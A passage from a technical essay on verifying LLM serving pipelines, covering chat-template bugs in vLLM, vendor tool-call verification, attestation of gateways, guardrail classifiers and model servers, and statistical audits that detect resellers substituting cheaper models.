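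1. A Kimi prompt has to end with a marker that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its code declares by name, and Kimi's code did not declare the one that adds this marker. vLLM silently dropped the setting, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
2. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template expected text, and printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt.
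3. Some earlier messages contained tool-call identifiers in an irregular format, which the model imitated. vLLM's parser accepted only the official format and discarded the calls. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them.

After Moonshot corrected its files, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model's output. A digest of the weights would have been the same before and after the correction.

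Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare hosts. It sends each host 4,000 requests and calculates two scores. Trigger similarity measures how closely the host matches Moonshot's service in when it calls a tool. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that have the required format.

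The test can't demand perfect agreement, because the model picks its words partly at random. In repeated runs, Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% on trigger similarity for the model below, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host or serving program | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
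| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

Groq's calls all had the right format, but its service often differed from Moonshot's on when to make one. Together had the opposite problem. The scores don't identify the cause, and templates are only one possibility. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI later traced many odd benchmark results to the settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens. The announcement also introduced a successor test with six checks, including image handling and long answers. It gives scores only for Moonshot's own service and promises a public leaderboard of hosts.

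Tests of behaviour can also mistake a different prompt for a different model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models locally and added instructions to the prompts, as an honest host might. Two existing methods that compare text wrongly reported a substituted model in 67% and 53% of cases. The *AgentProv* method, which compares the model's choices among equivalent tools, did so in 7%. Being less affected by the prompt helps when checking the weights, but someone checking the interpreted input would want to know about the added instructions. The number of prompt tokens that a host reports is a useful clue, because added instructions increase it.

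### Four remedies

Operators have four main ways to keep the interpreted inputs consistent. None of them covers all three of the failures described above:

| Remedy | Classifier reads 512 of 2,000 tokens | Text returns as different IDs | Kimi prompt lacks its last marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attest the tokenizer and template files | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Pass token IDs between services | Missed | Prevented | Found, if someone compares the IDs with a correct prompt |
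| Agree on one canonical form of the text | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Record the span each classifier examined | Found | Missed | Missed |

A measurement can cover the tokenizer and template files, just as Tinfoil's chain of hashes covers the weights. This takes little extra work and rules out an outdated vocabulary or an altered template. It would not have revealed the missing marker, because the template was the published one and vLLM called it incorrectly. The measurement therefore has to cover the serving code as well.

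The receipt must also record the settings in each request. For example, to turn off reasoning in Kimi K2.5 on vLLM, a client sends a setting that the server passes to the template. Tsyrulnikov's proposed receipt format has no fields for the tokenizer, the template or these settings. An operator could include the tokenizer and template files in the model hash, but recording the settings would require a new version of the format.

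**Passing token IDs.** Developers who train models on the models' own output already pass token IDs instead of text, because the training program has to score the exact tokens the model generated. LMSYS (2026) calls this "token-in-token-out". Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of both the prompt, after applying the template, and the answer. An auditor who has the request can build the prompt with a trusted copy of the software and compare the IDs. This comparison would have exposed the missing marker on the first request. The host has to cooperate by returning the IDs, which OpenAI's public service, for example, does not do.

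A guardrail with its own tokenizer can't use the model's token IDs, because each ID has meaning only within its own vocabulary. In Qwen2.5, 19 stands for the character "4" and 151,645 for the end of a turn. In another vocabulary, 19 may stand for something else, and a vocabulary with 50,000 entries has no ID 151,645. Renumbering the guardrail's vocabulary would not help, because the guardrail learned in training what each of its own IDs means. *Say Anything but This* points out that changing IDs without retraining typically damages a model's performance. A guardrail from the same model family may share the vocabulary, but it usually needs its own template around the text.

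The guardrail can instead run after the tokenizer service. It decodes the model's token IDs with the model's vocabulary, encodes the text with its own tokenizer, and signs its verdict together with a hash of the model's IDs. The model server checks that hash against the IDs it received. In the six-service example, the input classifier moves one place down the path, and its decision contains c4, the hash of the tokens, instead of b7, the hash of the text. The decoder must keep special tokens distinct from ordinary text with the same characters.

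**One canonical form.** The gateway could normalize all text and put every request into a standard layout, and later services could refuse anything in another form. This removes differences in Unicode and in the format of old messages. For example, Moonshot renames tool-call identifiers and recommends that other hosts do the same. The normalization has to be mild, because some kinds of Unicode normalization turn "x²" into "x2", which changes the meaning of a formula. Services may also still turn the same canonical text into different tokens if they apply different templates or vocabularies.

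**Recording the span.** The classifier's signed decision could include the first and last positions it examined, counted in characters of the decoded text. The model server would then refuse any prompt that the approved spans did not fully cover. For the 2,000-token prompt, the classifier would have to approve at least four windows instead of one. An operator could reduce this work by exempting its standing instructions, which reviewers have already read, if the policy identifies them by their hash.

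## Combining strong, weak and missing evidence

An operator can rarely get equally good evidence for every service. In the six-service example, the operator might run the gateway and both classifiers in TEEs, leave the tokenizer service on an older machine without one, and buy access to the model from a company that offers no attestation. Even with a TEE, a processor can measure the code it loads but can't show who trained a model or whether a provider deletes prompts afterwards. For those facts, the client has at most a statement from someone it must trust.

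### Phala's graded claims

Phala's receipts point to a stored session with the evidence about the provider that answered. Phala's *TCB and Claims* explains how to read it. Each claim in the session has a status. *Asserted* means that evidence supports the claim, *refuted* that evidence contradicts it, and *unknown* that the verifier didn't establish it either way. Each claim also has a source:

| Source | Basis of the claim |
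|---|---|
| `hardware_proven` | A hardware attestation that the gateway verified |
| `verifier_derived` | The gateway's own inference from evidence it checked |
| `provider_asserted` | The provider's statement, without independent proof |
| `operator_asserted` | The gateway operator's declaration |

Six claims are common:

- The processor has a genuine TEE, tied to the connection.
- Its trusted computing base (the hardware, firmware and software on which the protection depends) is up to date.
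- The operating system is a known good version.
- The serving software comes from reviewed source or a documented build.
- The GPU's attestation is genuine and recent.
- The model's weights have a reviewed history.

For example, the second claim is asserted if the firmware is current, refuted if it is outdated, and unknown if there is no evidence. The client then decides whether to accept outdated firmware.

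Phala acknowledges that it cannot generally prove where a model's weights came from. It also warns that a genuine GPU attestation doesn't by itself show that the GPU is connected to the processor handling the request. Without other evidence, an operator could present the attestation of one GPU and run the model on another, unprotected one. According to Intel's documentation for its verification service, the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between them. A GPU attestation alone is therefore weaker than one that covers both the GPU and the processor.

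The evidence may also stop at different points on the path. For some providers, Phala's gateway verifies the machine that runs the model. For others, it verifies only a router or broker that passes the request on. The client then has to rely on that program to check the model server, which it may not do.

### A rule for combining grades

Suppose the claim is that every service that handled the request ran an approved version of its software, whether or not it ran in a TEE. A client can combine the grades of the six services in two steps:

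1. The whole claim is refuted if any part is refuted. Otherwise, it is unknown if any part is unknown. It is asserted only if every part is asserted.
2. An asserted claim takes the weakest source among its parts. A refuted claim takes the source of the refutation.

The first step is how the logician Stephen Kleene defined "and" in his three-valued logic. The second needs a ranking of sources, and the table above gives a reasonable one, though a client may trust the gateway's operator more than the provider. Here is the rule applied to three versions of the example:

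| Service | Closed model provider | Attested model server | Attested model server, revoked output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware |
| Prompt rewriter | Asserted, verifier's inference | Asserted, verifier's inference | Asserted, verifier's inference |
| Input classifier | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware |
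| Tokenizer service | Asserted, operator's word | Asserted, operator's word | Asserted, operator's word |
| Model server | Unknown | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware |
| Output classifier | Asserted, hardware | Asserted, hardware | Refuted, hardware |
| **Whole claim** | **Unknown** | **Asserted, operator's word** | **Refuted, hardware** |

Even with the model server attested, the claim about the whole pipeline depends on the operator's word about the tokenizer service. Better evidence about the rewriter would not strengthen the claim, but moving the tokenizer service into an attested TEE would raise it to a verifier's inference. A cautious client may treat the operator's word as unknown, since a dishonest operator would give the same assurance.

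Under this rule, the number of weak parts doesn't affect the grade. A claim with one inference gets the same grade as a claim with six, although six offer more chances for a mistake. The client should therefore keep the whole table, not just the last row. The table covers only the programs, so the seven links between them need their own grades. A single asserted part is enough for a claim that needs only one of several services, such as "at least one classifier approved the answer".

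### What "verified" can hide

Phala's gateway forwards a prompt only if its check of the provider returns `verified`. Privatemode is one provider that gets this result. Phala runs Privatemode's proxy beside the gateway and measures it, and the proxy checks the servers behind it. Because the gateway doesn't examine the provider's hardware signature itself, it records the TEE claim as asserted, with the source `verifier_derived`. The other five common claims are unknown. A provider with hardware proof for its processor and GPU also gets `verified`.

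The label can appear even when a claim has been refuted, because a check can succeed on a machine with outdated firmware. The result may also come from a recent check rather than one made for this request, since Phala stores evidence briefly and refreshes it in the background. Phala's catalogue has another label for models that it offers confidentially, but a request for one of these models can still fail if no provider serving it at that moment passes the check.

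A client can avoid relying on the label by reading the session first and naming it in the request. The gateway then uses that exact connection or returns an error without forwarding anything. A session's identifier changes each time the gateway re-verifies the provider, so the client must look it up shortly before use. Phala's suggested policy requires hardware proof of the TEE, which excludes Privatemode.

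Archiving can also lose the detail. Phala now keeps the full set of claims only in the session, though an earlier edition of the documentation placed them in the receipt as well. A customer who saves receipts without sessions will have the word "verified" but not the claims that support it.

### Two roots of trust for one component

A claim that depends on every service gets the grade of its weakest part. Two pieces of evidence for the same fact about one service are stronger than either alone if the client requires them to agree, because an attacker then has to forge both. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of forging each, the chance of forging both would be 0.01%.

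Apple uses this approach in its extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. The machines there have Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that an attacker could use to extract users' data, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key that a verifier accepts without further proof. A key stolen from one vendor should therefore not be enough to pass off modified software as genuine. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet to defend against supply-chain attacks.

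A second vendor doesn't help if the approved software has a fault, because both roots of trust would accurately attest to the same faulty program. The client also still depends on Apple, which approves the software. Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually during a preview in the summer of 2026, so the same claim may deserve a lower grade for an early request than for a later one. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes a similar system for other operators, with separately verifiable roots of trust on commercially available hardware.

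### Submodules in RFC 9711

A gateway that passes on evidence about six services needs a format that keeps the grades separate. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published as RFC 9711, defines a signed set of claims that can contain submodules, one for each part of a system. A submodule has one of three forms:

- A plain set of claims, for a part without a signing key of its own. The key of the outer token protects it.
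- A nested token, which the part has signed with its own key.
- A digest of a set of claims that travels separately.

In the example, the gateway's token could contain a nested token from the input classifier and a plain set of claims about the tokenizer service. The gateway's signature covers both, but only the classifier's submodule contains evidence signed by another machine, so a client has to trust the gateway for the claims about the tokenizer service. A client that checked only the outer signature would not detect this difference.

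Putting the GPU's token inside the processor's token also binds the two together. If they were sent side by side, an attacker could replace the attestation of a faulty part with a good one from another device. Even with nesting, the client has to trust the processor's measured software to have requested the attestation from the right GPU.

Submodules inherit nothing from the outer token, so a claim that the gateway's firmware is current doesn't extend to the classifier. RFC 9711 doesn't define what a submodule represents, so the six owners would have to agree on that. It also provides four results for comparing a measurement with its expected value: the comparison succeeded, it failed, it didn't run (perhaps because the machine ran out of memory), or there was no measurement to compare. A client might retry if the comparison didn't run but choose another server if the measurement is absent.

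### What a summary leaves out

Many clients won't want to examine six tokens, but they can ask a verifier to do it and accept a signed attestation result. *EAT Attestation Results* (Voit, Trofimov and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format with a result for each submodule and an optional overall status. The overall status must not indicate more trust than the worst submodule result, so a good result for the gateway cannot compensate for a bad one for the classifier.

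SLSA's *Verification Summary* does the same for files. A verifier compares an artifact's attestations with a policy and signs a record that identifies the verifier, the artifact and the policy. The record also gives the time, the result (PASSED or FAILED) and the SLSA levels the artifact reached, and it can count the dependencies at each level. A summary for the input classifier's image could show that 38 dependencies reached Level 1 and two did not, without naming the two.

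The summary leaves out the original attestations, though it can list their addresses and digests. This is partly deliberate because, according to SLSA, a publisher may need to keep a supplier confidential or avoid revealing that a release fixes a security flaw that isn't yet public. But the only possible results are PASSED and FAILED, so a reader can't tell whether a failure came from contradictory or missing evidence. If the result is PASSED, the reader has to obtain the policy to find out which gaps in the evidence it allowed.

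Anyone who accepts a verifier's summary also has to trust the verifier to be honest, run sound software and apply the right policy. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for its encrypted model service. On AMD machines, Cohere's proxy program examines the evidence on the customer's side and relies on an outside verifier, NVIDIA, only for the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's verification service examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes and contains the policy's name and hash. The customer has to trust that Intel applied that policy.

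Intel also lets customers check this service by providing proof that the service's programs ran unmodified inside Intel's own enclaves. The proof protects against a rogue operator, but it adds little for someone who distrusts Intel, because it depends on Intel's hardware.

### A provider that offers no attestation

If the model server belongs to a company that offers no attestation, an attested gateway can still record the server's TLS certificate. A valid certificate shows the client that the gateway reached whoever controls the provider's domain. This rules out an ordinary impostor but doesn't show which model answered.

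Liu and colleagues recommend that providers sign each response, which would give clients stronger evidence. The published code of BitRouter, a program that routes requests to models, can process such signatures from the provider NEAR. These signatures cover the model's name and the hashes of the request and the response, and a verifier can trace the signing key to an attestation. If a closed provider signed the same fields, the client could show that no gateway had altered the text and that the provider had named model M. The client would still have to trust the provider that the name was correct, although a signed false statement would be useful evidence in a dispute.

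The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests detect a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, such as a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision.

Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples per version failed to distinguish the output of four open models from that of quantized copies. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although earlier classifiers of this kind had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a hidden instruction generally made models from three other developers give their name as Llama.

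Cai and colleagues also tried model equality testing, which compares the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model and estimates whether both could have come from the same distribution. With two large models, the test had some success when the quantized version answered every request. When the quantized version answered only 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate it is designed to have with an honest provider.

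Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to its tokens, gave a clearer signal. But the provider can withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model to compare them against. Cai and colleagues considered TEEs the most robust solution. In their test of a small model with 64 simultaneous requests, a TEE reduced throughput by about 3% and delayed the first token by 11 milliseconds.

### Later substitution audits

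In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models at three of them. A fingerprinting program sent each service specially designed prompts and matched the answers to known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of model and service, the answers matched a model other than the one on sale.

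In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% error rate would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 on average, so false alarms can hardly explain all 11. Some individual matches are doubtful, though. Two services selling GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5, which seems too close for so small a model. At another service, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, an unlikely substitute because it costs more. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for substitution, not as proof.

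Fingerprinting also failed to detect a large drop in accuracy. The fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical questions fell from about 84% on the official service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the right model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money.

Newer tests are cheaper and seem more accurate. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. Sixteen cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test that raises them 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

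Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on a different habit. Models that are asked to pick a number or a colour at random favour certain answers, and the favourites differ between models. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the official service each of five such questions 1,000 times and stores the counts.
2. The auditor asks the suspected reseller each question 50 times.
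3. For each question *j*, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It gives a value *p*ⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services had the same preferences.
4. The auditor combines the five values by computing *T*, the average of tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)], and then *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π. A result of 0.05 or less counts as a failure.

This formula gives most weight to the question that best separates the models. If four questions give *p*ⱼ = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is about 0.005, while a plain average would be 0.4.

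Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four advertised models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per question, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. However, a change of settings can also make the right model fail. And a reseller that recognises the questions can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

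A reseller might also substitute the model on only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect this. It first adjusts for differences that affect a whole batch of answers, such as a different temperature setting, and then counts the answers that remain unusual for the advertised model. The developers report that it needs few requests to detect low rates of substitution.

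A test also needs a trustworthy reference. Cai and colleagues used open models, which an auditor can run independently. For a closed model, the reference is usually the provider's own service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a provider that substitutes the model everywhere. An auditor could compare the provider's answers with older ones, but a difference might only reflect an announced update.

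| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | The gateway reached the provider's domain | Which model answered |
| Provider's signature | The provider named the model and sent this text | Whether the name is true |
| Statistical test | Whether a service behaved like the reference on the test questions | Which model answered a particular request |

In Phala's terms, a passed test should leave the claim "this response came from model M" unknown, because the test used other requests. A failed test can refute the broader claim that the service runs M with the advertised settings. Before concluding that the service runs a different model, the auditor has to rule out a changed setting or an added instruction.
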